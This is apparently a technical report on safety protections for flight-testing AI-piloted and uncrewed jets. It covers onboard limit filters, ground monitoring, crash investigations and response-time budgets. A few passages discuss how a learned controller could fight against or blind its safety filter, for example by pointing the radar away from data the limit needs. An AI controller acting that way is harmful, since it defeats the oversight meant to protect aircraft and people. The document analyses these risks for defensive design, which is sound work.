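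The turn radius increases with the square of the speed. At 300 metres per second, the same bank gives a radius of 5.3 kilometres. A steeper bank shortens the turn but puts more load on the aircraft, and at 75 degrees the turn uses almost all of a 4 g limit. A range must also leave room between the filter's boundary and its own termination line. If the two coincide, a gust could push a jet across the line and lead to its destruction, even if the jet is working properly and following the filter's commands.

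### Fourteen attempts to break the limits

Guardrails flew on five X-62A flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, with 14 test points. Singletary and colleagues believe this was the first time a full-size fixed-wing aircraft had used a controller built on control barrier functions, the mathematics behind the safe set. The pilots deliberately tried to exceed limits on load, altitude and position.

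In the load test, the limits were 0.2 and 4 g, and the pilot pulled hard enough to command much more than 4 g. For this limit, Guardrails caps the command at 4 g instead of blending commands.

In the altitude test, the filter enforced a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to fly through each in turn, but the aircraft stayed between them. The blending factor never reached 1, so the pilot always had some control. The factor fell quickly when he turned away from the limit.

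The position test started with the jet flying straight at a virtual boundary. Guardrails banked the jet until it flew alongside the boundary. The pilot then commanded hard rolls towards the forbidden side for about 25 seconds, and the filter reduced them to almost nothing.

The last tests combined all three kinds of limit. One lasted ten minutes and included several attempts to break the limits. In another, the jet was banked at about 75 degrees when it reached the altitude floor and the boundary at nearly the same time. The pilot pulled hard to get away from the floor, and Guardrails let the jet climb but capped the command at 4 g.

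Singletary and colleagues report that all 14 test points succeeded, although the measured load exceeded its limits by a fraction of a g several times. Guardrails kept the *command* within the limits, but the aircraft overshot because its response is more complicated than the one modeled. The overshoot hardly matters if 4 g is a comfort limit for the pilot, but it would be a failure if 4 g were the most that a damaged wing could take. The simplest remedy is to lower the cap. With an overshoot of 0.3 g, a cap of 3.7 g would keep the load at or below 4 g.

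Fourteen successes are also a small sample, compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 percent by the calculation used earlier for the dogfights. The mathematics behind Guardrails is a better reason for confidence than the number of successes, but it guarantees safety only if the aircraft behaves like the model.

A human flew the aircraft in every test, but Singletary and colleagues intend the filter for AI controllers too. A pilot who is trying to break a limit is a demanding test of the filter, but the pilot feels the aircraft resist and knows why. A network trained without the filter would have no experience of its commands not having their normal effect, and might respond with increasingly extreme commands. Hobbs and colleagues planned to compare networks trained with and without run-time assurance, which would show how much this matters. A learned controller might also fly in ways that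 the backup turn can't handle, since the turn assumes that the aircraft is upright, with less than 90 degrees of bank.

However, a load limit could be very useful with such a controller. A minimum of 0.2 g would have constrained the X-62A agent that made its crew float when it turned left by pushing the nose down.

Singletary and colleagues list several weaknesses of their own system:

- It began to intervene quite far from the altitude floor, which reduced the space in which the pilot had full control.
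- The aircraft bobbed gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. A sharper blend would reduce this, but it would also take more control away from the pilot.
- The transition into the turn near a boundary could be more gradual.
- Some tests involved rapid losses of speed, which the filter did nothing to prevent.
- It doesn't yet avoid other aircraft.

Loss of speed deserves the most attention because Guardrails doesn't control the throttle or limit airspeed. A jet could stay within every limit on load, height and position while slowing towards a stall.

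### The X-62A flights of April 2026

The 27 intercepts mentioned earlier were part of HAVE HEAT, one of two X-62A test programmes that the Air Force announced in August 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* attributes that count to Lockheed Martin, which supplied the sensor. The company also supplied the system that generated the agents, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

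The companion programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, has enhanced safety rules meant to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits set by the user, as Kohler explains in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The programme also put another company's agent on the aircraft. Rules that work with any supplier's agent would save a team from rebuilding its safety case each time it changed the software.

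The announcements give too little detail to judge these rules. They do not specify which limits the rules covered, whether the rules blocked commands or disconnected the agent, or how often they were triggered and how often they failed. They also do not specify whether the rules were active during the 27 intercepts, which were part of the other programme. The intercepts show that an agent could use a real sensor in flight, but they are weak evidence about the agent's safety limits.

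The next upgrade will add a radar, which may create a new problem for those limits. The Aviationist quotes a 2024 Air Force request for a system in which learned software could "directly control the sensors". If an onboard limit relies on the same radar to keep the jet away from other aircraft, an agent that points the radar elsewhere could cut off the data the limit needs. The limit needs either its own source of position data or the ability to override the agent's control of the radar.

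### How onboard limits fail

An onboard limit can work as designed and still leave the aircraft in danger, usually because its designers assumed something false. The most basic assumption is that its measurements are right. Hobbs and colleagues include loss of GPS, loss of data and loss of sensing among the conditions that could lead to a collision or take the aircraft out of its airspace. As with telemetry, false data can be worse than missing data. If the measured position is wrong by 500 metres, a boundary filter can start its turn 500 metres too late. Auto GCAS also relies on comparing the aircraft's position with a stored map, which may not show a new mast or crane if it is out of date.

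A predictive limit also depends on its model of the aircraft. If damage prevents the jet in the earlier example from banking more than 55 degrees, but the filter's model still allows 60, the true turn radius is 2.9 kilometres instead of the predicted 2.4. A turn that should just miss the boundary would then cross it by half a kilometre, and nothing would look wrong until the turn began. The aircraft could check its predictions in flight, as suggested earlier for the rudder alarm, and widen its margins when the predictions prove wrong.

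Hazards that nobody wrote down are harder to guard against because the aircraft gives no sign that a limit is missing. The speed losses in the Guardrails tests are a mild example. Other hazards are hard to express as a single number. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a quick pass through another jet's wake may be harmless, but staying in it can wear out the aircraft or cause a loss of control. They train the network to avoid the wake and ask the safety pilot to watch for it. An uncrewed jet would need another solution, such as a limit on how many seconds it may spend in the wake.

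Two sensible limits can also conflict. Pulling up to avoid the ground could put an aircraft in the path of another. AFRL's separate system for avoiding mid-air collisions chooses between nine manoeuvres, including pushing the nose down, which is dangerous near the ground. AFRL's engineers therefore set out to combine it with the ground-avoidance system so that each would account for the other's hazard. Guardrails handles several limits in a similar way, by checking one simulated manoeuvre against all of them. This is safer than giving each limit its own recovery manoeuvre, which might break another limit.

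A subtler conflict can arise when one limit supervises another. In the design that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, a safety trip switches off both the experimental software and the filter around it. If the filter caps the load at 4 g, the trip is set at 4.2 g, and the aircraft overshoots to 4.3 g while turning away from a boundary, the trip would disconnect the filter mid-turn. A safety pilot could finish the turn, but on an uncrewed jet the recovery mode might level the wings and fly straight across the boundary. The trip needs to be set above the largest overshoot the team expects from the filter, and the recovery mode needs data on the boundary's location.

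Finally, even a limit with a very low rate of false alarms can often act when it isn't needed. A limit that checks 20 times per second makes 144,000 checks in a two-hour flight, so one false alarm per 100,000 checks would cause an average of about 1.4 needless interventions per flight. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove most of those caused by random noise, but it would also delay necessary interventions by a tenth of a second.

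When a limit trips needlessly, the team usually loses a test point, but the trip can be dangerous if the jet is close to another aircraft whose pilot expects the jet to keep turning. Before loosening a limit that trips too often, the team should use the recorded data from each trip to find out whether the limit, the sensor or the controller was at fault.

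## What ground monitoring has caught and missed

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from an airport owned by General Atomics in the California desert. The crash destroyed the jet but injured nobody. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, an error the company found in a joint review with the Air Force. Engineers changed the software, and flights resumed on 20 May, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*.

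Public accounts of the crash do not describe what the ground crew saw or did. Air Data News noted afterwards that the company had given no details of the sequence of events, and later announcements added only the cause. Nobody outside the programme can tell whether the crew had any warning, or whether an order from the ground could have helped. Official investigations of three older crashes give much more detail about what went wrong and when signs of trouble appeared.

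### An error inside the autopilot

The YFQ-42A's autopilot is separate from its mission autonomy (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, 2026). An operator who switched off the mission autonomy would therefore still have depended on the faulty autopilot software.

*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) describes a new "non-linear inversion" autopilot that General Atomics developed for hard manoeuvres. This kind of autopilot uses a model of the aircraft to calculate which control-surface movements will produce the desired motion. If the model has the wrong weight or centre of gravity, the calculated movements will be wrong too.

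Suppose a 3,000-kilogram jet has its centre of gravity 5 centimetres from the position the autopilot uses. These numbers are invented because the company hasn't disclosed the size of the error. In level flight, the lift would produce an unexpected turning force of 3,000 × 9.81 × 0.05, or about 1,470 newton-metres. If the jet's resistance to pitching is 10,000 kilogram-metres squared, the nose would be rotating at about 8 degrees per second after one second with no correction. The autopilot would normally measure this motion and correct much of it, but just after take-off it has little height in which to do so.

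The same autopilot contains the YFQ-42A's envelope limits, which stop commands from overstressing the aircraft or taking it outside its safe range of flight. These limits can block an excessive command from the mission autonomy, but they protect much less against an error in the autopilot's own model. For example, a lift limit that is correct for a light aircraft could allow too little lift for a heavy one.

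A ground team can best catch this kind of error before take-off. It can weigh the aircraft, add the fuel and stores loaded afterwards, and compare the result with the weight and centre of gravity the autopilot is using. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, the jet stays on the ground. The autopilot should also transmit both values during flight, because they change as fuel burns and an error might appear only after take-off. It isn't public whether General Atomics made either check.

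The company's president, David Alexander, told Aviation Week that the new autopilot had "like 43 flights", compared with 9.3 million hours on the company's standard one. One loss in 43 flights is a rate of 2.3 percent, but an estimate based on a single loss is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 12 percent.

Even this wide range is approximate. Alexander gave the figure in June, after flights had resumed, so it probably includes some flights with the corrected software, and the jet presumably crashed before the 43rd flight. The correction should have lowered the risk, but showing that the new rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 flights without a loss, as with the dogfights.

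The company accumulated the 9.3 million hours over nearly 700,000 flights of long-endurance drones that, in Alexander's words, "don't do heavy maneuvers". Those flights may show that the company knows how to develop a reliable autopilot, but they provide little reassurance about the new one because they didn't test it.

On the day of the crash, a General Atomics spokesman said that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended" (*Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident*, 2026). The aircraft was a total loss, so this can only be true of the safeguards for people. Even for those, the evidence is weak, because desert crashes often injure nobody, whatever the precautions. The company also said in the same statement that it was premature to speculate about the circumstances, so it was too early to know which safeguards had worked.

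The Air Force's programme head, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, told Defense One that the response to the crash supported accepting risk in testing rather than in operations. That policy is reasonable if the tests are done away from people, since it is better to find an error in a prototype than in a fleet. But it doesn't settle whether the team could have found this error on the ground.

### A propeller blade that failed in an instant

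A prototype of Joby's electric air taxi crashed near Jolon, California, on 16 February 2022, while the team was testing it beyond the speeds it would reach in service. A pilot was flying it from the ground, with a chase aircraft alongside. The prototype had six tilting propellers, each with five blades. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the aircraft took off at about 9:42 and climbed to 11,000 feet, where it completed its first test point. It then descended and accelerated to 181 knots. At about 9:58, a blade broke off the inboard propeller on the right wing and hit the propeller beside it. Other propellers and motors then separated, the remote pilot lost control, and the aircraft rolled into an inverted dive.

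Joby studied a cockpit video frame by frame and found that the propeller looked normal seconds before the failure. About 0.07 seconds before separating, the blade appeared to be at a steeper angle than the others. Video at 30 frames per second would show that for about two frames, so a camera feed to the control room couldn't have given anyone time to react.

The blade angle in the flight data also looked normal. A single actuator set the angle of all five blades through a mechanical linkage, and it was commanding an ordinary cruise angle when the blade broke. The video showed that some blades were steeper than that, but a control-room display of the commanded angle would have looked normal throughout. The aircraft would have needed a sensor on the blades to detect the difference.

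Vibration was a better sign, and the onboard recorder shows it growing rapidly after the aircraft reached the test speed. The propeller had settled at a speed near one of its natural frequencies, where small forces can build up into large vibrations. Engineers had predicted this resonance but hadn't expected it to be so strong in cruise. The NTSB doesn't say how many seconds the growth lasted or whether the ground received the readings live. The only material it lists as captured off the aircraft is video.

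The earliest signs were in data from previous flights. The inboard propellers on the two wings were mirror images, so they should have behaved alike. But the right one's tilt actuators had been more active in every cruise condition, the loads in its tilt linkage had been higher, and the resonance had been stronger. Joby recognised the significance of this pattern only when it reviewed the data after the crash.

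A ground team can find such a difference without a detailed prediction by plotting each reading from one side against the same reading from the other. It can then ask why they differ. This is easier between flights than during a dive, when an engineer has a few seconds at most.

Scerri (2024), in *Lessons learned from Joby's 2022 eVTOL accident*, questions whether the team had enough time between test points. The first test point was a three-minute run at 175 knots, and the dive began about 90 seconds after it ended. He suggests that a longer look at the data might have revealed an anomaly and led the team to postpone the dive. He also notes that batteries limit the time available for test points. The charge had apparently fallen to about half in less than 15 minutes of flight.

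The interactions that excited the propeller became significant only above the aircraft's design speed limit, and a resonance can make the response rise much faster than the load. Going from 175 to 181 knots could therefore have increased the propeller's response by much more than the aerodynamic loads, which grow roughly with the square of speed and would have risen by about 7 percent. For a test point like this, the team could land, recharge and study the first run before deciding on the second. This requires another take-off, but the team can review the data without the battery draining in the meantime.

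Inspections hadn't revealed the problem either. Joby had checked every blade with ultrasound the day before, and the first blade to fail appeared typical. The NTSB concluded that the high speed and the anomalous tilt mechanism together had probably pushed the blades beyond their designed angles, which a blade inspection wouldn't have detected.

The crash also destroyed the unit that recorded vibration and strain-gauge data, and only one of three other onboard recorders held complete data. Investigators reconstructed much of the failure from the cockpit camera, which was not built to survive a crash. Scerri suggests transmitting both video and strain data in future tests.

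The crash injured no one because the aircraft was unoccupied and came down in an uninhabited area. The main wreckage landed about half a nautical mile from the point of the first failure, but motors, propellers and lighter pieces lay up to 4 nautical miles beyond it. A test range that plans only for an aircraft to fall intact could clear too small an area.

### A wing that slowly changed shape

NASA's Helios, an uncrewed flying wing with a span of 247 feet, gave its ground team much more time. AeroVironment built and operated it for research into very long flights on solar power and hydrogen fuel cells. Noll, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Investigation of the Helios Prototype Aircraft Mishap*, describe its last flight, on 26 June 2003:

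1. At 10:06, Helios took off from the Hawaiian island of Kauai.
2. At 10:22 and again at 10:24, turbulence bent the wing upwards much more than normal. The nose began to rise and fall gently, but the motion soon died away.
3. At about 10:36, the aircraft met more turbulence, and this time the wing stayed bent.
4. The nose began to rise and fall again. The swings in airspeed roughly doubled with each cycle.
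5. Helios exceeded its design airspeed. The air pressure broke parts of the wing's leading edge and tore off skin and solar cells, and the aircraft fell into the sea inside the test range.

The ground team had telemetry and workstations for specialists in weather, dynamics, stability and control, and an observer followed in a helicopter. The first two signs of trouble came 12 to 14 minutes before the final bending, and the flight continued after both.

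At the time of that decision, the first two oscillations could have seemed reassuring, because a stable aircraft should settle after a disturbance. The shape of the wing was more worrying. A team could set a test limit for upward bending, allow less time at larger bends, and treat a second breach as a reason to stop even if the aircraft recovers from both.

Stopping might not have saved Helios. The return to the runway could have taken it through more of the turbulence behind the island, and the team had already worried about landing such a flexible aircraft in wind. But an early decision would have given the team about ten minutes to look for calmer air or change the flight plan. Once the wing stayed bent and the oscillation started growing, the team had only a few cycles of the oscillation in which to respond.

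The doubling makes it possible to estimate how many:

cycles left = log₂(largest safe swing ÷ present swing)

If each swing is twice as large as the last and the aircraft can tolerate a swing of 8 knots, an alarm at 4 knots leaves one cycle to respond, and an alarm at 1 knot leaves three. If a cycle took 10 seconds, for example, those alarms would leave 10 and 30 seconds. An alarm at 1 knot might sound in ordinary turbulence, so a useful display would also show whether each swing is larger than the last. Three unrelated swings will be in rising order by chance one time in six, so the engineer still has to check how quickly they are growing.

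The board attributed the loss mainly to inadequate analysis before the flight. Engineers had added a fuel-cell pod of about 520 pounds at the centre of the wing and a 165-pound hydrogen tank towards each wingtip. These and other changes made Helios 735 pounds heavier than on its record high-altitude flight in 2001, an increase of 46 percent, and concentrated much of the load in three places. The available methods of analysis did not show how sensitive the aircraft was to turbulence when loaded this way. The specialists on the ground therefore judged their readings against a mistaken idea of what it could tolerate.

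An earlier Helios flight on 7 June, in unusually calm air, had gone well, and live measurements showed that the flexible wing was stable. Before the second flight, the team changed the angle of the wing tips and the pitch of the propellers, and strengthened part of the autopilot's response by 3 decibels, or about 40 percent. The team intended these changes to make Helios easier to handle in normal winds, but as a result the second flight tested new settings and rougher air at the same time.

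Noll and colleagues recommend more incremental flight testing after large changes to an aircraft. The programme was in its last year and couldn't extend its budget or schedule, which made a low-altitude test harder to consider. A control room can't make up for a missing step in this testing, because nobody has seen how the aircraft behaves in the conditions the step would have covered.

### A false airspeed and a switch that did nothing

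The X-31, a piloted research jet, crashed at Edwards on 19 January 1995 after ice blocked a tube that measured air pressure. Flight International reported that the NASA board concluded this tube supplied airspeed data to the cockpit, the flight control computers and the control room. All three therefore received the same false reading.

The computers adjusted the controls for a lower speed than the aircraft was flying. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the aircraft began to oscillate in every direction and pitched up beyond 90 degrees to the airflow. The pilot, Karl-Heinz Lang, ejected but was seriously injured.

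An aircraft measures airspeed by comparing the pressure in a forward-facing tube with the pressure of the surrounding air. If ice seals the forward-facing tube, the pressure inside stays constant while the outside pressure rises during a descent. The difference shrinks, and the airspeed appears to fall. For an aircraft that stays at an airspeed of 250 knots after the tube freezes at 20,000 feet, the error grows like this:

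| Height | Airspeed shown |
|---|---|
| 20,000 ft | 250 knots |
| 19,000 ft | About 225 knots |
| 18,000 ft | About 200 knots |
| 17,000 ft | About 165 knots |

A falsely low airspeed reading is dangerous because the computer moves the control surfaces further at low speed, where they are less effective. The force they produce grows roughly with the square of speed, so a computer using 165 knots when the aircraft is flying at 250 would make the response about 2.3 times too strong. These figures illustrate the principle and aren't the X-31's own readings.

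Engineers in the control room could have checked the airspeed reading against the speed from range radar, after allowing for wind. When Lang noticed something abnormal, he told them he was switching on the heater for the pressure probe. They had the information to warn him that the probe fitted to the aircraft had no heater.

NASA lists the human errors behind this misunderstanding. Most of the test team didn't know that the switch was inoperative, and nobody had labelled it in the cockpit. The few who did know didn't get the information to Lang in time. NASA also lists poor information sharing and complacency in the control room, and reliance on the flight control system to report its own faults. The engineers mentioned earlier, who moved their headsets aside to talk privately, made this kind of failure more likely.

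The team had circulated a notice about the new probe but had no procedure to confirm that everyone had read and understood it. Displaying a list of equipment that is missing, disabled or different on each flight would be more reliable. The conductor could then answer a call such as "heater on" with "heater not fitted".

An operator of an uncrewed jet could be similarly confused if the system accepts a command to turn on a heater that the aircraft doesn't have. An accepted command proves only that a message arrived, so the display should show the heater's electrical current or temperature. The same precaution applies to Joby's blade angles.

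The team had also flown the unheated probe on more than 300 flights without trouble since installing it 20 months earlier, according to a talk summarised in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact*. The speaker, a test director on the programme, was in the control room on the day of the crash.

Those flights probably gave the team confidence, but they tested icing only if the aircraft flew in icing conditions. If one flight in 100 did, the 300 flights would include about three tests of the probe in icing, and three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 percent. A team should therefore count how often a part has faced the condition that could make it fail, as well as how often it has flown.

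In its safety analysis, the team had also failed to identify that a fault in this system could be catastrophic. If it had, the hazard analysis described earlier should have led to an independent airspeed source or a rule to stay clear of icing conditions. Either would have protected the aircraft better than relying on the right person in the control room to speak up.

### Flights that the ground stopped in time

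Well-documented examples of a control room stopping a flight before an accident are hard to find, but the Helios investigation contains one. On the calm flight of 7 June 2003, leaks in the coolant system and compressed-air lines prevented the team from starting the fuel cell, so they ended the flight about 15 hours after take-off. The aircraft flew again 19 days later.

This was a sensible decision, but it isn't clear that it saved Helios. The fuel cell was one of the main things the team wanted to test, so there was less reason to continue without it. Noll and colleagues don't describe the leaks as an immediate danger to the aircraft. The case is better evidence that a ground team can recognise a slow fault and bring an aircraft home than that it can prevent a crash in the last few seconds.

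A second example that meets the same standard is hard to find. The Fire Scout and Tekever recoveries described earlier were successes for ground control, but no engineer in either case spotted a dangerous trend in telemetry and called a stop before control was lost.

Such calls probably happen fairly often. Build-up testing depends on engineers who pause when a reading differs from the forecast, and most of those pauses end with a repeated test point or an early landing. With no accident to investigate, the team usually can't prove that continuing would have caused one. An engineer who stops a test at 80 percent of a structural limit may have prevented a broken wing or may have reacted to a faulty strain gauge. The team may find the fault after landing, but it can't observe how the flight would have gone without the call.

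### Why the published record is biased

Crashes are much more likely to become public than tests that ground teams stopped in time. The NTSB has a legal duty to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States. Its investigators can collect any data that came from the aircraft, including telemetry, as a speaker explained in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Working With The NTSB*. A company that stops a test in time usually keeps the same kind of data to itself. Scerri describes accident reports as how lessons from a test programme reach the wider industry, but these reports leave out most of what teams learn from flights that end safely.

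The effect can be very large. Suppose every loss becomes public but only 2 percent of successful calls do. The table starts with 1,000 faults that would each destroy an aircraft unless the ground stopped the test. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Faults the ground really catches | Published saves | Published losses | Catch rate in the published record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 500 | 2% |
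| 90% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 99% | 20 | 10 | 67% |

Faults that ground monitoring catches are probably reported less often than those it misses, so even a control room that catches nine faults in ten could appear to miss most of them. The few cases described here therefore can't establish a success rate for ground monitoring, but they can show how a warning goes unnoticed, arrives too late or fails to reach the right person.

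The public record is also more detailed for older and civilian aircraft than for the new military jets, whose developers now most need the lessons. NASA published a long account of Helios, and the Joby report came out about two years after the crash with supporting documents, some of them redacted. The YFQ-42A was a military prototype competing for orders when it crashed, and General Atomics and the Air Force have released little beyond the cause.

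Accidents also reveal mistakes by people on the ground, such as the false termination command that destroyed a Global Hawk in 1999 and the engine cut that brought down a Watchkeeper in 2018. The public is unlikely to hear about an operator who nearly sends the wrong command but notices in time. The record can therefore understate both how often ground control creates hazards and how often it prevents them.

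Hindsight adds another distortion, because investigators know which reading mattered. Joby's aircraft had three mirrored pairs of propellers, so comparing 20 readings for each pair would have given engineers 60 comparisons per flight. If each had a 5 percent chance of looking odd for a harmless reason, about three would do so on an average flight. The differences between the inboard propellers were more suspicious than random noise because they were consistent across flights, but they would still have been much harder to single out before the crash than afterwards.

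A programme can reduce these biases in its own records. For every stop call, including false alarms, it can log the first abnormal reading, the times of the call and the aircraft's response, and what engineers later found. After each flight, someone who wasn't in the control room can search the recorded data for limit breaches that nobody called.

Suppose the team caught 18 real breaches during flights and found another 6 afterwards. Its catch rate would be 18 out of 24, or 75 percent, although with so few events the true rate could be from about 53 to 90 percent. The log would also show whether the missed breaches were brief, poorly displayed or outside anyone's assigned task. It would still omit hazards that no sensor measured, such as those involving the angle of Joby's individual blades.

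## Choosing which protections sit on the ground and which on the aircraft

The Helios team had time to deal with a coolant leak by bringing the aircraft home, but nobody on the ground could have reacted to the propeller blade that broke on Joby's air taxi. A test team can sort such hazards before a flight by applying three tests to each one:

- **Time:** can the protection finish its work before the harm occurs?
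- **Knowledge:** does it have the data that reveal the fault, and a rule or a person able to recognise it?
- **Independence:** could the same cause defeat this protection and its backup?

A protection that fails on time or knowledge doesn't control the hazard at all. Independence determines how much a second protection adds.

### Adding up the response time

For a response from the ground, the sum is:

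time needed = telemetry delay + recognition + decision + call or command + reaction + recovery

Recognition lasts from when a reading appears on the screen until someone realises it is wrong. Reaction is the time the operator takes to respond to the call, plus the time the order takes to reach the aircraft over the command link. Recovery ends when the aircraft is out of danger. The team compares the total of these three times with the time to harm, which starts at the first measurable sign of the problem.

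The figures below are invented and are optimistic about ground-based protections. They assume that an engineer is already watching the right reading during a short manoeuvre and is allowed to call the abort directly.

| Step | Engineer and remote operator | Safety pilot | Onboard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data delay | 0.2 s | None | 0.05 s |
| Recognition | 1.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.05 s |
| Decision | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | None |
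| Call or command | 0.7 s | None | None |
| Reaction | 1.0 s | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| Recovery | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Total | 4.9 s | 2.8 s | 1.7 s |

A ground-based protection takes 3.4 seconds to start the recovery. The earlier turn example allowed 1.5 seconds for that delay, which gave a test limit of 5.1 g. With 3.4 seconds, the limit falls to 3.2 g, so the team could no longer fly a 4 g turn under that protection.

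The length of the call matters too. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Standard Calls* recommends saying critical calls three times and using "abort" rather than "knock it off" because "abort" has fewer syllables. The operator can act on the first "abort" and has to wait for a repetition only if they miss it.

### Measured human response times

Good measurements of control rooms are scarce, but researchers have timed remote pilots in simulators as they avoided other aircraft. Shively and Fern (2016), in *NASA UAS Integration Into the NAS Project Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations*, measured the time from an alert to the pilot's final command. In their main simulations, pilots faced one encounter after another, so they expected trouble.

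In *Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System Detect-and-Avoid Traffic Display*, Williams (2019) tried to make the alerts less expected by having 32 pilots search for forest fires with the camera of a simulated uncrewed aircraft and photograph them. Each pilot had to avoid two other aircraft during the 45-minute mission, and only one of the two alerts came with a sound.

Range safety officers make a narrower decision that they have practised. They often have only seconds to act, according to an old article in the engineering magazine Tech Briefs and to Null, Daiker and colleagues (2019) in *Human Systems Integration (HSI) for Safety-Critical Range Operations at Wallops Flight Facility*.

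| Situation | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The alert specifies the manoeuvre | 3.6 s | Shively and Fern, small study with 10 pilots |
| The pilot must choose a manoeuvre at once | 7.4 s | The same small study |
| The same, in a fuller simulation | About 15 s | Shively and Fern |
| The pilot must also consult air traffic control | About 25 s | Shively and Fern |
| Fairly unexpected alert with sound | 21 s | Williams |
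| Fairly unexpected silent alert | 40 s | Williams |
| Decision to destroy a rocket | 3 to 5 s | Tech Briefs |

Williams measured response times up to when the aircraft began to manoeuvre, and they usually include a call to air traffic control. In 5 of the 64 encounters, the pilot never noticed the alert. All five alerts were silent and occurred on control stations without an alert box in the pilot's main field of view. Adding the box cut the average response time to silent alerts from about 52 seconds to 28.

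An engineer who watches one system during a short test point should respond faster than these pilots, who were alone and busy with a camera. But the results suggest that it is unsafe to assume a two-second response to an alert that arrives in the third hour of a quiet flight.

Some decisions also take longer just before the deadline for making them. In *Response time to reject a takeoff*, Harris and Khan tested 16 professional pilots in a simulator. The pilots responded faster as the aircraft gained speed, but much more slowly just before the speed at which they would have to continue the take-off. A team should therefore rehearse faults close to its own stopping limits, where both stopping and continuing look reasonable.

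Civil autopilot tests allow for human delay. *ACJ 25.1329*, guidance from Europe's former Joint Aviation Authorities, has the tester introduce a fault and wait three seconds after the pilot becomes aware of it before correcting the aircraft's path. The US Federal Aviation Administration's equivalent, *AC 25.1329-1* (1965), applied a three-second delay to climb, cruise and descent, and a one-second delay to a low approach. It assumed that at least one pilot was monitoring the autopilot at all times.

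A ground team can introduce a fault in simulation, wait as long as its own people took to respond in rehearsal, and then check whether the jet can still recover. If it can't, the hazard needs an onboard limit or an earlier warning.

A better sensor can sometimes warn a remote pilot early enough. NASA (2020) studied small, low-power sensors that help remote pilots avoid other aircraft, and found that performance held up until the detection range fell to 2 nautical miles. It recommended a range of at least 2.5 nautical miles so that the pilot has time to respond. Two aircraft closing at 300 knots would cover that distance in 30 seconds.

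### A pass at 1,200 miles per hour

The X-62A dogfights are a good test of the time calculation. As described earlier, the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which leaves 1.1 seconds if that was their closing speed. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes these figures from a video about the programme, but the quote doesn't specify whether 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed.

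Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) treats 1,200 miles per hour as each jet's own speed. Two jets flying straight at each other at that speed would close at 2,400 miles per hour, leaving 0.6 seconds before they collided. The jets may have been passing safely to one side of each other, so neither figure means that they nearly collided.

A ground call takes longer than 1.1 seconds. On the invented figures above, a safety pilot and an onboard limit with a 1.5-second recovery would also be too late. If an onboard system needed 0.3 seconds to start an extra 5 g pull, then in the remaining 0.8 seconds the jet would move about 17 metres off its original path, less than twice the wingspan of an F-16.

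An earlier ground call wouldn't solve the problem, because a pass that looks safe when the engineer checks it may not stay safe. To leave 4.9 seconds, the engineer would have to recognise the danger when the jets were about 8,600 feet apart. At that distance, a pass that will miss by 2,000 feet is only about 13 degrees away from a collision course. A jet turning at 15 degrees per second could turn through that angle in less than a second.

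For this hazard, the protection has to be in place before the jets get close. The team could keep the jets at different heights during head-on passes, or set an onboard rule that stops either jet from turning towards the other within a certain distance. The control room can check beforehand that both jets are using the rule and the right heights.

### A fault that takes two minutes

Now suppose an uncrewed jet is flying alongside an airspace boundary 600 metres away. Its navigation starts to drift, and the jet moves towards the boundary at 5 metres per second while its own computer shows it on course. It will cross the line in 120 seconds. (These numbers are invented.)

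The range's radar shows the jet's true position. An alarm in the control room goes off when the radar and the jet's reported position differ by 100 metres, which happens after 20 seconds, with 100 seconds left. The engineers spend 20 seconds checking a second radar, and the jet needs 10 seconds to turn away. The table uses Williams's times for everything else and ignores the telemetry delay, which is a fraction of a second.

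| Alarm | Noticing, deciding and sending | Checking and turning | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sound, average response | 21 s | 30 s | 49 s |
| Silent, average response | 40 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Slowest response recorded | 67 s | 30 s | 3 s |

Ground control can respond in time, even at its slowest. An onboard boundary limit that uses the same navigation could respond in a fraction of a second, but it would not trigger because its position data show the jet on course.

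People can also miss a slow fault for a long time. FAA's *ANM-99-01* (2022) describes an incident that the National Transportation Safety Board began investigating in 1991. An airliner was cruising at 31,000 feet when its crew saw failure lights for the inertial navigation system, checked their instruments and found the aircraft banked steeply to the right. It lost nearly 10,000 feet and approached the speed of sound before they recovered. The investigation found that an autopilot failure could slowly roll an aircraft into such a bank. The pilots missed the roll even though they were in the cockpit with working instruments, so a control room shouldn't rely on someone spotting a slow drift without an alarm.

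### Who can recognise the fault

For each hazard, the team should work out which reading would reveal it, where that reading is available, and whether someone can write a rule for it in advance.

The aircraft has detailed data about its own motion, even when the radio link fades. Ground control has radar, reports from the chase aircraft, records of earlier flights and people who know the purpose of the test. In the earlier example of a jet that mistakes its chase aircraft for the target, the onboard load and height limits use correct data, but they can't stop the mistake because nothing in those data identifies the right target.

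Onboard limits catch only the faults that someone specified in advance. People can notice others, but only if they know what a normal flight looks like. Serhan and Williamson, in *Comparing Piloting Options for Prototype Flight Test*, describe how Archer Aviation, a company developing an electric air taxi, prepares its engineers by running each flight plan in a simulator with real flight hardware and different winds, then reviewing the results before the flight. The engineers might learn to expect five degrees more pitch in a stronger headwind. Without that preparation, they could mistake the extra pitch for a fault or attribute a real fault to the wind.

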